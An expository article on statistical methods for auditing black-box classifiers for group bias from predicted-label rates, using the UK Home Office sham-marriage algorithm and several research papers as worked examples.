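# Detecting bias in a black-box classifier from differences in predicted-label rates between population groups

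## What an outside observer sees, and what bias can mean

A classifier assigns labels, such as "creditworthy" to a loan applicant or "needs an audit" to a tax return. It is a black box to anyone who cannot inspect how it works. Most people with a reason to ask whether a classifier is biased are in that position, and often the only figures they can get are its predicted-label rates, the share of each population group that receives a particular label. Researchers, courts and regulators compare these rates between groups as evidence of discrimination. The strength of that evidence depends on what "bias" means and on what else the observer knows about the groups.

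The British Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a classifier of this sort on engaged couples. Registrars must refer a proposed marriage to the ministry if either partner is subject to immigration control, and an algorithm has sorted these referrals since at least April 2019. *Sham marriages and algorithmic decision making in the Home Office* (2021), a notice from Public Law Project, the legal charity that obtained the first documents, describes the two labels. Red means officials should investigate whether the marriage is a sham, entered into to get around immigration law, and green means they need not.

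The charity spent years trying to learn more. The tool was a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many decision trees, and Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making risks to fairness* reports that it used eight criteria and later six. Three of the eight became public: the couple's age difference, the number of trips they had shared, and any unusual behavior the registrar had noticed. The Home Office withheld the others, arguing that people could game them. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals over freedom of information requests, sided with the Home Office in 2023. In *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024), the Upper Tribunal rejected the charity's challenge to that ruling on the criteria.

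So the main evidence was a graph in the ministry's own equality assessment, showing the share of couples rated red for a handful of nationalities. Joseph Tomlinson, a professor of public law, described it to the First-tier Tribunal. Between 20% and 25% of couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner came out red, against about 15% of those with a Pakistani partner and about 10% of those with an Indian one. (The Greek and Bulgarian figures rest on fewer than 500 marriages.)

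Public Law Project reads the graph as evidence of indirect discrimination. The Home Office disagrees and told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the system "is not indirectly biased" (*Home Office algorithm to detect sham marriages may contain built-in discrimination*, 2021). Tomlinson compared the red rates with each nationality's numbers in the migrant population and suggested that a consistent tool would fail nationalities in proportion to their size. That doesn't follow, because a red rate already divides by the number of couples the tool assessed, so a small nationality can have a high rate under a consistent standard.

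Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told the tribunal that the differences could come from bias in the tool or its training data, from real differences in how common sham marriages are across groups, or from both, and that the disclosed material was not enough to determine which. Simple arithmetic shows why he was right.

### Right and wrong labels

Suppose somebody knew the truth about every case. Each person would then fall into one of four cells, according to whether the label is in fact true of them and whether the classifier assigned it. The table of these four counts is the confusion matrix. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, fill one in for an imaginary bank that preselects the mortgage applicants it expects to repay on time:

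| | Experienced workers | Young workers |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (repay, preselected) | 600 | 60 |
| False negatives (repay, passed over) | 1,400 | 140 |
| False positives (don't repay, preselected) | 1,200 | 540 |
| True negatives (don't repay, passed over) | 2,800 | 1,260 |
| All applicants | 6,000 | 2,000 |

"Positive" only means that the label applies. It can be good news, as here, or bad news, as with a red rating.

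The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive. It is 33% among the experienced workers (2,000 of 6,000 repay) and 10% among the young workers (200 of 2,000). The true positive rate is the share of real positives that the classifier labels positive, which is 30% in both groups (600 of 2,000 for the experienced and 60 of 200 for the young). The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that the classifier labels positive, which is also 30% in both groups (1,200 of 4,000 and 540 of 1,800).

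An outsider sees none of this. The outsider sees that the bank preselected 1,800 of 6,000 experienced workers and 600 of 2,000 young ones.

Using a confusion matrix also requires knowing the true labels. For mortgages, these become known with time, but for sham marriages the "true" label is the verdict of an investigation. Binns pointed out that if officials distrust couples with a ten-year age gap and investigate them harder, they will find more shams among those couples than among others with the same real rate, and the records will seem to confirm the suspicion.

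### Three meanings of bias

One meaning of bias is a failure of demographic parity, also called statistical parity, which requires all groups to have the same predicted-label rate. The condition ignores whether any label is correct, and therefore, as *Maximal Fairness* (2023) points out, it also ignores base rates. Bargh and colleagues observe that many legal and professional frameworks rely on it because it needs no ground truth. The American four-fifths rule for hiring is a similar test that compares groups' selection rates. The main objection, which Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky raise in *A Machine Learning-based Framework towards Assessment of Labelers' Biases*, is that comparing selection rates cannot separate correct labels from erroneous ones.

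Someone who cares about wrongful flags will want equalized odds instead, which requires all groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) splits this into two requirements: people for whom the label is true must have the same chance of receiving it whatever their group, and the same must hold among people for whom it is false. A genuine couple with an Albanian partner would then run the same risk of a red rating as a genuine couple with an Indian partner. Checking for equalized odds requires the full confusion matrix for each group.

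The remaining meaning of bias concerns the rule behind the decisions. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, model a decision maker who uses the available information to estimate each person's probability of a good outcome, such as repaying a loan, and says yes whenever the estimate reaches a cut-off. They define discrimination as applying different cut-offs to different groups, so that two applicants with the same estimated chance of repaying can get different answers. A decision maker who applies the same cut-off to everyone does not discriminate under this definition, however unequal the results. The definition takes the estimates as given, which is a weakness when they come from skewed records. For example, a model trained on the records of Binns's overzealous investigators could apply one cut-off to everybody and still overstate the risk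 of some couples.

These meanings conflict in realistic cases as well as contrived ones. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) gives an example, taken from earlier work, in which professional thieves reoffend 90% of the time and amateurs 10%. One group contains 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and the other contains 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. The classifier predicts that every professional will reoffend and that no amateur will, regardless of group.

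In the mostly professional group, 91 people reoffend and 19 do not. The classifier wrongly flags 10 of those 19, a false positive rate of 53%. In the mostly amateur group, 91 people do not reoffend, and the classifier wrongly flags one of them, a rate of about 1%. The classifier applies the same standard to both groups, yet it badly violates equalized odds. It also badly violates demographic parity, since it flags 91% of one group and 9% of the other.

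A decision maker can make error rates roughly equal between two groups by using a different cut-off for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which a risk score means the same probability in both groups, but the base rates are 50% and 30%. With a single cut-off of 0.50, the false positive rates are 26.7% in the first group and 9.3% in the second, and the classifier misses 28.2% of the real positives in the first group and 52.6% in the second. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and reduces its miss rate to 26.6%, both close to the first group's rates. But a person with a score of 0.40 then gets the label in the second group and not in the first.

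People disagree about which of these is unfair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) favors a single cut-off. It argues that the usual legal and economic ideas of fairness concern how a decision maker treats people at the margin, whereas error rates also average over people far from the margin and so depend on the mix of risks in each group. Critics reply that innocent people in the high-risk group are still wrongly flagged more often, though they did nothing to deserve their group's average. The arithmetic can't settle this dispute, but it does show why anyone who alleges or denies bias should say which sense they mean.

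### The rate identity

A group's predicted-label rate depends on its base rate and its error rates through one equation. Take a group of N people with base rate b, true positive rate t and false positive rate f. It contains bN real positives, of whom the classifier labels a share t, giving btN true positives. It contains (1 − b)N real negatives, of whom the classifier labels a share f, giving (1 − b)fN false positives. Everyone with the label is one or the other, so adding the two and dividing by N gives

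predicted-label rate = b × t + (1 − b) × f

A group's rate of positive predictions equals its base rate times its true positive rate, plus its false positive rate times one minus its base rate. This holds for any classifier that gives a yes-or-no label, however it works inside. Sabato and Yom-Tov (2026) build their whole method on this equation in *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics*.

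Suppose two groups have base rates of 30% and 50%, and a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly. Its predicted-label rates are 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31% and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%. An outsider who sees this gap of 14 percentage points may well suspect that the classifier's error rates differ between the groups, even though they are equal.

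The reverse case is worse because equal rates look reassuring. If both predicted-label rates are held at 45% and the true positive rate is 0.8 in both groups, true positives account for only 24 of the first group's 45 percentage points. The other 21 must be false positives, which come from the 70% of the group who are real negatives. The first group's false positive rate is therefore 0.21 / 0.70 = 0.30, three times the second group's.

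| | Base rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Predicted-label rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors, group 1 | 30% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 31% |
| Equal errors, group 2 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 45% |
| Equal label rates, group 1 | 30% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 45% |
| Equal label rates, group 2 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 45% |

In a group of 1,000 that is 210 people wrongly labeled, against 50 in the other group, and the outsider sees 45% and 45%.

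The identity can be rewritten as f + b(t − f), so if two groups share the same t and f, the gap between their predicted-label rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by (t − f). Demographic parity and equalized odds can therefore hold together only if the base rates are equal or t equals f. When t equals f, the classifier gives the label to real positives and real negatives at the same rate, so its predictions carry no information about the true label. Bargh and colleagues reach the same result graphically. In their example, an imaginary bank satisfies both conditions despite base rates of 33% and 10%, because it preselects 30% of everyone regardless of whether they will repay.

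Predicted-label rates therefore show whether a classifier satisfies demographic parity, apart from sampling error. They don't determine whether it satisfies equalized odds, because each group contributes one equation with three unknowns, or two if the base rates are known. Sabato and Yom-Tov give an example with two equally large regions. The label is true of 30% of people in the first and 70% in the second, and the classifier assigns it to 50% and 70%, respectively. These rates fit a classifier that makes no mistakes in the second region and wrongly labels two-sevenths of the real negatives in the first, for an overall error of 10%. They also fit a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.35 and a true positive rate of 0.85 in both regions, which satisfies equalized odds but gets 25% of people wrong.

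A double standard is no easier to detect from predicted-label rates, because the gap between groups can be wider under a single cut-off than under separate ones. Putting the error rates from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* into the identity gives predicted-label rates of about 49% and 21% when both groups share a cut-off, and about 49% and 41% when the second group has its own.

### What else an observer would need

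Base rates are the most obvious missing information. If two groups have the same base rate, equal error rates would give them equal predicted-label rates, so any real gap proves that the classifier violates equalized odds. If the base rates are known but differ, they still limit the possible error rates.

Even a rough idea of the base rates can help show whether equal error rates are plausible, as with the Home Office tool. Since t − f cannot exceed 1, equal error rates would require the base rates to differ by at least as much as the red rates do. The tool rated Romanian and Albanian couples red at least 10 percentage points more often than Indian ones, so sham marriages would have to be at least 10 percentage points more common among them. Yet openDemocracy's *Thousands of couples face 'humiliating' Home Office sham marriage checks* found that of 107,432 referrals between 2016 and 2022,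 the ministry judged only 1,319, or 1.2%, to be shams. This makes equal error rates look doubtful but doesn't rule them out, because the ministry dropped about 92,000 of the referrals within the 28-day notice period and may have missed shams among them, and the total isn't broken down by nationality. According to Public Law Project's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*, the only evidence that the affected nationalities have more sham marriages is the tool's own output, which can't be used to check the tool.

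Later outcomes are another source of evidence. If the borrowers a bank accepts from one group repay more often than those it accepts from another, the bank may have held the first group to a higher cut-off. This comparison, called the outcome test, has its own problems, but it can provide evidence of a double standard, which label rates alone do not.

An auditor who can submit two applications that differ only in a marker of group membership, such as a name, doesn't need to know the base rates to see whether the marker changes the label. This experiment is feasible for many hiring and lending systems because they accept applications from anyone, but the Home Office tool only takes couples who have given notice of marriage to a registrar.

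## Measuring differences in label rates

An observer who has only predicted-label rates, as in the Home Office case, can still work out how much the rates differ between groups and whether chance could explain the difference. In this section, "bias" means a failure of demographic parity.

### The gap, the impact ratio and the odds ratio

Suppose a classifier recommends 30% of the men who apply for a job and 24% of the women. The label-rate gap is the difference between the two rates, 6 percentage points. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so the women's is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80. The odds ratio is the women's odds divided by the men's, where a group's odds are the share who get the label divided by the share who don't. The women's odds are 0.24 / 0.76 = 0.316 and the men's are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.429, so the odds ratio is 0.74.

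The gap and the ratio often disagree about which of two classifiers is more biased. Rates of 90% and 70% are 20 points apart and have a ratio of 0.78, while rates of 10% and 1% are only 9 points apart and have a ratio of 0.10. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, found the same disagreement in published results for five face recognition algorithms. Among Asian faces, algorithm 1 failed on 35% of women and 20% of men, and algorithm 5 failed on 10% of women and 3% of men. By the gap, algorithm 1 was the most biased of the five and algorithm 5 the least. By the ratio, algorithm 1 was the least biased and algorithm 5 came fourth. (These are error rates, but the arithmetic is the same for label rates.)

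The impact ratio also depends on which label the observer counts. The Home Office tool's red rates of about 10% and up to 25% differ by a factor of up to 2.5. The corresponding green rates of 90% and 75% give an impact ratio of 0.83, which sounds much milder and would pass the usual American threshold. The difference in rates is 15 percentage points for either label. The odds ratio is 3 for red and 1/3 for green, so switching labels only inverts it. However, readers easily mistake an odds ratio of 3 for three times the rate, when the rate here is 2.5 times as high.

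No single measure is right for every purpose. An auditor does best to publish each group's label rates, since anyone can compute the other measures from them.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for the impact ratio comes from American employment law. Four agencies, including the EEOC (1978), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, set it out in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Guidelines generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", and generally don't treat a rate above four-fifths that way. The women's rate in the example is exactly four-fifths of the highest group's rate, a case the Guidelines don't address. With 1,000 women applying, one fewer recommendation would put their rate below the threshold.

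A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting made a group's applicant pool atypical. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at the same procedure used elsewhere.

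They also start from the selection rates of the whole hiring process (the "bottom line") and usually leave its components alone if those rates show no adverse impact. A screening classifier that favors men could therefore escape attention if later interviews favor women.

Under the guidelines, adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated the procedure, for example with data showing that test scores predict job performance. So when a procedure fails demographic parity, the employer has to justify it. Raghavan and Kim (2026) warn against mistaking the rule for the legal definition of discrimination, since courts have generally refused to let it decide even whether a plaintiff has an initial case. They also consider it a crude measure that flags some practices that don't warrant further scrutiny and misses others that do.

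The guidelines may soon be rescinded. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), Justice Department lawyers argued that unequal results should matter only as evidence of intentional discrimination, and that liability for the results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race. They concluded that the guidelines, which were still in effect at the time, are unconstitutional. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026, effective January 2027, and the EEOC said that rescinding the guidelines would not affect how other agencies apply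 them.

This dispute is partly about what bias means. Under the guidelines, unequal rates are themselves a problem unless the employer can justify them, while the Justice Department's lawyers treat them only as evidence of how the employer makes decisions.

### Ruling out chance

The ratio alone ignores how many people each rate is based on. Suppose two groups of 100 people have the same true selection rate of 27%. By chance, one group's observed rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about a third of the time. With 1,000 people in each group, this happens about one time in 400.

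An early paper, *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, showed that the rule can lead to large errors, both finding a disparity where none exists and missing a real one. In the simulations of *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, the rule often indicated a disparity between groups that did not differ, and adding a significance test eliminated many of these false alarms. Yet comparing a single figure with a fixed threshold is still standard practice in fairness audits, according to Ferrara (2026) in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*.

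The usual significance test for two groups is the pooled two-proportion z-test. It starts from the assumption that both groups have the same true rate. The best estimate of that rate is the pooled rate p, the total number of people with the label divided by the total number of people. For groups of size n₁ and n₂ with observed rates p₁ and p₂,

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if the true rates were equal. So z is the observed gap measured in standard errors. If the true rates are equal, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. By convention, analysts call a z outside that range statistically significant.

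With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the pooled rate in the hiring example is 27% and the standard error is √(0.27 × 0.73 × 0.002), or about 0.020. The gap of 0.06 is about three times as large. Three cases show how much the number of people matters:

| Rates | People per group | Impact ratio | z | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 24% | 1,000 | 0.80 | 3.0 | 2.1 to 9.9 points |
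| 30% and 24% | 100 | 0.80 | 0.96 | −6.3 to 18.3 points |
| 30.0% and 29.7% | 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.17 to 0.43 points |

The impact ratio is the same for groups of 100 as for groups of 1,000, although a gap this large between groups of 100 would arise by chance about a third of the time. Judged by z alone, the classifier with a million people per group would seem the most biased of the three, even though its gap is only 0.3 points. An audit therefore has to report both the size of the difference and its significance. The interval in the last column shows both, because it gives the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well.

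The interval also helps auditors avoid treating a non-significant result as evidence that the classifier is unbiased. With 100 people per group, the data are consistent with a classifier that favors women by 6 points or one that favors men by 18, so the sample is too small to tell whether the classifier is biased. An auditor needs about 860 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 24% at the 5% level, and about 365,000 per group for rates of 30.0% and 29.7%. Ivrissimtzis's group proposes using this required sample size as a measure of bias, with a smaller number meaning more bias. On the Asian faces, this measure ranks algorithm 5 as the least biased and algorithm 1 as the next least, which matches neither the ranking by gap nor the ranking by ratio.

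When the auditor has every decision and not just a sample, the 6-point gap is a fact about those 2,000 applicants and needs no test. A test matters for conclusions about future applicants, because it shows whether chance differences in who applied could easily have produced the gap. It also assumes that the decisions are independent. If the same person applies ten times and gets the same answer each time, those ten records contain less information than decisions about ten different people.

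### Small groups

The z-test relies on an approximation that is unreliable when counts are small, so Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, choose between two methods based on the counts. They compare a group with everyone outside it and count the people with and without the label on each side. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a variant of the z-test that estimates each side's variance separately. Otherwise they use a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a flat prior that treats all sets of population shares as equally likely and updates it with the four counts. They then draw many sets of shares from the updated distribution and calculate the gap in label rates between the two sides for each set. If the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero, they conclude that the classifier violates demographic parity.

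Some groups are too small for any method to detect a disadvantage. When half the population gets the unfavorable label, Ferrara and colleagues calculate that a group of ten can show a significant disadvantage only if at least nine of its members get it. When 90% of the population gets it, the group needs at least 35 members, all of whom must get it. At that rate, every member of a group of 20 would get the label 12% of the time by chance. Audits of intersectional groups, such as women over 60 of one ethnicity, soon involve groups this small.

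(The same paper treats the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2 on the gap. That is a different test and a far laxer one when rates are low, since rates of 10% and 1% would pass it.)

An auditor can avoid the approximation, but doing so takes more data. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) builds confidence intervals from Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value at any sample size. Under worst-case assumptions, establishing a gap of 5 points with 95% confidence takes more than 11,900 examples, split evenly between the groups, compared with about 1,540 for the z-test. Ethayarajh's example was a gap in accuracy, but the method also covers demographic parity. WinoBias, then the largest dataset for testing gender bias in how systems link pronouns to people, had 3,160 examples, enough to establish a gap of about 10 points.

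### Many groups

The Home Office graph covered several nationalities, and comparing them two at a time soon becomes unwieldy. The chi-square test covers all the groups at once. If group k has nₖ members and a label rate of pₖ, and p is again the pooled rate, the statistic is

χ² = Σ nₖ(pₖ − p)² / ( p(1 − p) )

where the sum runs over the groups. It is zero when all the observed rates are equal and grows as they spread out. With two groups it is simply z squared. Take four groups of 500 people, three with a rate of 30% and one with 22%. The pooled rate is 28% and χ² is 11.9, well above 7.8, the 5% threshold for four groups. Like z, it grows with the number of people, so it can't serve as a measure of how large the differences are. Raghavan and Kim class it with the four-fifths rule as a "statistical parity test", since both compare only how often each group gets the positive outcome.

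A significant χ² doesn't identify the group that stands out. An auditor who wants to know will test each group against the rest, and that creates a new problem. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if every true rate is the same. (Repeating one test every time new data arrive has a similar effect, for which sequential tests exist.)

The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. It misses many real differences when there are a lot of groups. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict method that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the differences the auditor reports. Each test has a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the true rates are equal. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest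 to largest and compares the one in position i with a limit of 0.05 × i/m. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its limit and reports that difference and every one before it.

Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.017, 0.019 and 0.021, and the other five are all above 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits for the first five positions are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025. The fifth p-value is below its limit, so all five differences count as significant, even though the third p-value exceeds its limit. Under Bonferroni, only the first two would count, because the limit for every test is 0.005. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent and under some kinds of positive dependence.

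The auditor may also want one number for how much the rates differ overall, the between-group label heterogeneity. The obvious candidates are the variance of the observed rates and the distance between the highest and the lowest. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that such measures come out too large, because each observed rate contains sampling noise and noise spreads the rates further apart. For the variance they give the exact amount:

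expected variance of observed rates = variance of true rates + average sampling variance of the groups

One of their simulations has 100 groups of 50 people, all with a true rate of 80%, so the true variance between groups is zero. Each group's sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, so the observed rates have a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, and the highest and lowest will typically be more than 25 points apart. This also affects the four-fifths rule, which compares every group with the highest observed rate. Among many small groups, that rate is probably high partly by chance. The inflation can also mislead an auditor who compares attributes. A classifier may look more biased by language than by age only because there are more languages than age bands, and fewer people in each language group.

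The basic correction estimates each group's sampling variance, subtracts the average of these from the observed variance of the rates, and replaces any negative result with zero. This gives a good single estimate but no margin of error. The common way to get one is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample with replacement from each group's own records, recomputes the statistic, and repeats this many times. But the original rates already contain sampling noise, and resampling adds about the same amount again. The correction subtracts only one of these amounts, so the bootstrap estimates still include the other.

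Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both. If r is a group's rate in a bootstrap sample and n is its size, their double-corrected estimator subtracts the average over the groups of

2r(1 − r)/n − r(1 − r)/n²

from the variance of the resampled rates. They tested it on 1,000 simulated datasets per scenario, counting how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance. When all the true rates were equal, the uncorrected and single-corrected intervals never did, and the double-corrected ones did more than 99% of the time. When both rates and group sizes varied, the figures were 10% without correction, 60% with one correction and 93% with two.

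Correcting the intervals can change the finding. Lum's team trained a classifier to predict who earns more than $50,000, using the Adult dataset of 1994 census records, which researchers often use to study fairness. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences in the true positive rate between races and between age groups, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. Some of the groups were tiny, with the oldest age band making up 0.1% of the test data.

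### Many labels

When an image tagger has thousands of labels, the auditor also has to decide which to examine. Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, studied this problem using Open Images, a public collection of millions of pictures with nearly 20,000 labels. Checking so many labels by hand was impractical, so they used only the machine's predictions. "Man" and "woman" were also predicted labels, and the researchers ranked every other label by how much more strongly it was associated with one than with the other.

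They called this difference the association gap. For a label y and some measure of association A,

association gap = A(woman, y) − A(man, y)

If A is the share of "woman" or "man" images that also carry label y, the association gap is the ordinary label-rate gap. Another choice is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which linguists use to find words that occur together more often than chance would produce. If p(x) and p(y) are the shares of images with labels x and y, and p(x, y) is the share with both, then

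PMI(x, y) = ln[ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero when two labels are independent. The PMI gap for a label y is one group's PMI with y minus the other's. The subtraction cancels p(y), so the gap equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' rates for y.

Normalized pointwise mutual information (nPMI) divides PMI by the negative logarithm of the joint share:

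nPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / ( −ln p(x, y) )

It ranges from −1 for labels that never occur together, through 0 for independent labels, to 1 for labels that always occur together. The paper prints the denominator without the minus sign, which would reverse the sign of every gap. Aka and colleagues also tried a version that divides by −ln p(y).

An invented example shows what the normalization does. Let "woman" and "man" each apply to 20% of images, and take three other labels:

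| | Rate with "woman" | Rate with "man" | Overall rate | Label-rate gap | PMI gap | nPMI gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label A | 16% | 8% | 10% | 8 points | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Label B | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02 points | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| Label C | 0.04% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.039 points | 3.69 | 0.32 |

The label-rate gap ranks the labels A, C, B, while PMI ranks them C, B, A and nPMI ranks them C, A, B. Because nPMI divides PMI by −ln p(x, y), it shrinks the scores of rare labels. A common label can therefore outrank a rare one whose ratio is somewhat higher, but not one whose ratio is extreme.

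The real data behaved much the same way. The 100 labels with the largest label-rate gaps each appeared on at least 6,104 images, while the top 100 by PMI appeared on between 15 and 10,551. The labels most skewed toward "woman" included "Happiness" and "Fashion" when ranked by label-rate gap, but "Treggings" (126 images) and a hairstyle called "Dido Flip" (140 images) when ranked by PMI. The nPMI list included both "Dido Flip" and "Long Hair", which appeared on 56,832 images. Two of the other measures tested, a variant of PMI and the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, shared only seven of their top 100 labels. Which labels an auditor reports as most biased therefore depends partly on the formula used.

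Aka's team recommended nPMI because it surfaced both common and rare labels, and released a tool for exploring it. They attributed PMI's tendency to rank rare labels highly to noise. If a label appears on a handful of "woman" images and a single "man" image, the ratio is large but means little. Normalizing reduces this effect but doesn't test whether a given difference is noise. Testing all 20,000 labels at the 5% level would flag about 1,000 of them even if none truly differed, so comparing many labels requires a correction such as Benjamini–Hochberg, just as comparing many groups does.

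They also described the gaps as biases the model had learned, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Even a perfect tagger would produce a gap for "Long Hair" if long hair is more common among the women in these pictures than among the men. They left open whether nPMI would be useful when there are only a few labels, as in loan decisions.

### Variation within a group

Another approach is to compare within-group label heterogeneity, which is how mixed the labels are inside each group. With a yes-or-no label, it is a poor guide to bias. If a share p of a group gets the label, the heterogeneity, measured as variance, is p(1 − p). Groups with label rates of 30% and 70% both have a heterogeneity of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the comparison misses the 40-point gap between them.

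For two groups with rates p and q, the difference in heterogeneity is

p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)(1 − p − q)

The difference in heterogeneity between two groups is zero when their label rates are equal, and also whenever the rates add up to 100%. When the rates add up to nearly 100%, even a large gap between them produces only a small difference in heterogeneity. For example, rates of 50% and 40% give heterogeneities of 0.25 and 0.24. A real difference in heterogeneity proves that the rates differ, but anyone who can compute the heterogeneity already has the rates, which also show which group's rate is higher.

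The 40-point difference in label rates contributes to the variance between groups. If the two groups are equally large and have rates of 30% and 70%, the overall rate is 50% and the overall variance of the label is 0.25. Of this, 0.21 is variance within the groups and 0.04 is variance between them. The chi-square statistic is the between-group share of the overall variance, here 16%, multiplied by the total number of people.

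With more than two labels, the usual measure of within-group heterogeneity is entropy. If each member gets exactly one label and label j goes to a share pⱼ of the group,

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

The entropy of a group's predicted labels is zero when everyone in the group gets the same label and highest when all labels are equally common. Comparing entropy between groups can reveal a difference in the range of labels they receive, which a single label's rate does not. Suppose a job recommender spreads men evenly over ten occupations and women evenly over two. The entropy is 3.3 bits for men and 1 bit for women because the women see a narrower range of jobs.

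Entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which labels they belong to. Suppose a lender approves 60% of one group, sends 30% to manual review and rejects 10%, while it approves 10% of another group, sends 30% to review and rejects 60%. Both groups have an entropy of about 1.3 bits. To see the difference, an auditor has to compare the groups' rates label by label, or add up the absolute differences and halve the total. Here that gives 50%, the share of one group whose labels would have to change to match the other group's rates.

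Small samples inflate the measured spread between groups, but they lower measured entropy. A sample of 20 people can show at most 20 of 100 possible labels, so a small group's labels tend to look less varied than they are.

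## What label rates prove when the base rates are known

Every measure in the previous section uses only predicted-label rates. An observer who also knows the base rates can sometimes prove something about a classifier's errors, so in this section "bias" means a violation of equalized odds, where the true positive rate or the false positive rate differs between groups.

Sabato and Yom-Tov (2020) developed the main method for doing this in *Bounding the Fairness and Accuracy of Classifiers from Population Statistics*. Their motivating example is an American health insurer that uses an unpublished method to label people "at risk" of diabetes. The insurer publishes only how many people it labels in each state, and government agencies publish how common diabetes is there. Sabato and Yom-Tov's method uses each group's share of the population, base rate and predicted-label rate to calculate the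 least unfairness the classifier could have. In 2026 they published an extended version of the paper with a faster algorithm and more tests.

### Two groups fit almost anything

In their example of two equally large regions, the left region has a base rate of 30% and a predicted-label rate of 50%, and the right region has 70% for both.

The classifier's lowest possible error rate, given these figures, is 10%. At that minimum, all the mistakes are in the left region, where the classifier gives the label to two-sevenths of the real negatives.

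Now suppose instead that the classifier satisfies equalized odds. By the rate identity, a group's predicted-label rate is f + b(t − f), where b is its base rate, t its true positive rate and f its false positive rate. If both regions share t and f, then

0.5 = f + 0.3(t − f)

0.7 = f + 0.7(t − f)

Subtracting one equation from the other gives t − f = 0.5, so f must be 0.35 and t must be 0.85. The classifier then misclassifies 29% of people in the left region and 21% in the right, or 25% overall. If a company claimed that this classifier had both equalized odds and 90% accuracy, at least one of those claims would be false.

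The same equation gives a general test for equalized odds. The graph of f + b(t − f) against the base rate b is a straight line from f, at a base rate of zero, to t, at a base rate of 100%. If a classifier satisfies equalized odds, every group's predicted-label rate lies on this line. In the example, the line is 35% plus half the base rate.

Two groups with different base rates always lie on some straight line, so they almost always fit. They fail to fit only when the line would need a t or f below 0 or above 100%. This happens whenever the label rates differ by more than the base rates do, because t − f cannot exceed 1. It can also happen with a flatter line that is too high or too low.

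The classifier that flags every professional thief and no amateur is an example. It flags 91% of the mostly professional group and 9% of the mostly amateur one, a difference of 82 points. The base rates are 82.7% and 17.3%, a difference of about 65 points. These four numbers prove that the classifier violates equalized odds. But it applies the same standard to everyone, so the violation is not evidence of a double standard.

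### A third group

Suppose there is also a middle region, the same size as each of the others, with a base rate of 50%. If the classifier satisfies equalized odds, it must label 60% of people there. Suppose it labels 40% instead.

| Region | Base rate | Predicted-label rate | Rate on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Right | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Middle | 50% | 40% | 60% |

No single pair of error rates can produce all three label rates, so the classifier violates equalized odds. The figures don't show which region the classifier treats differently. They also don't show whether the middle region's label rate is low because it misses more real positives there or because it wrongly labels fewer real negatives.

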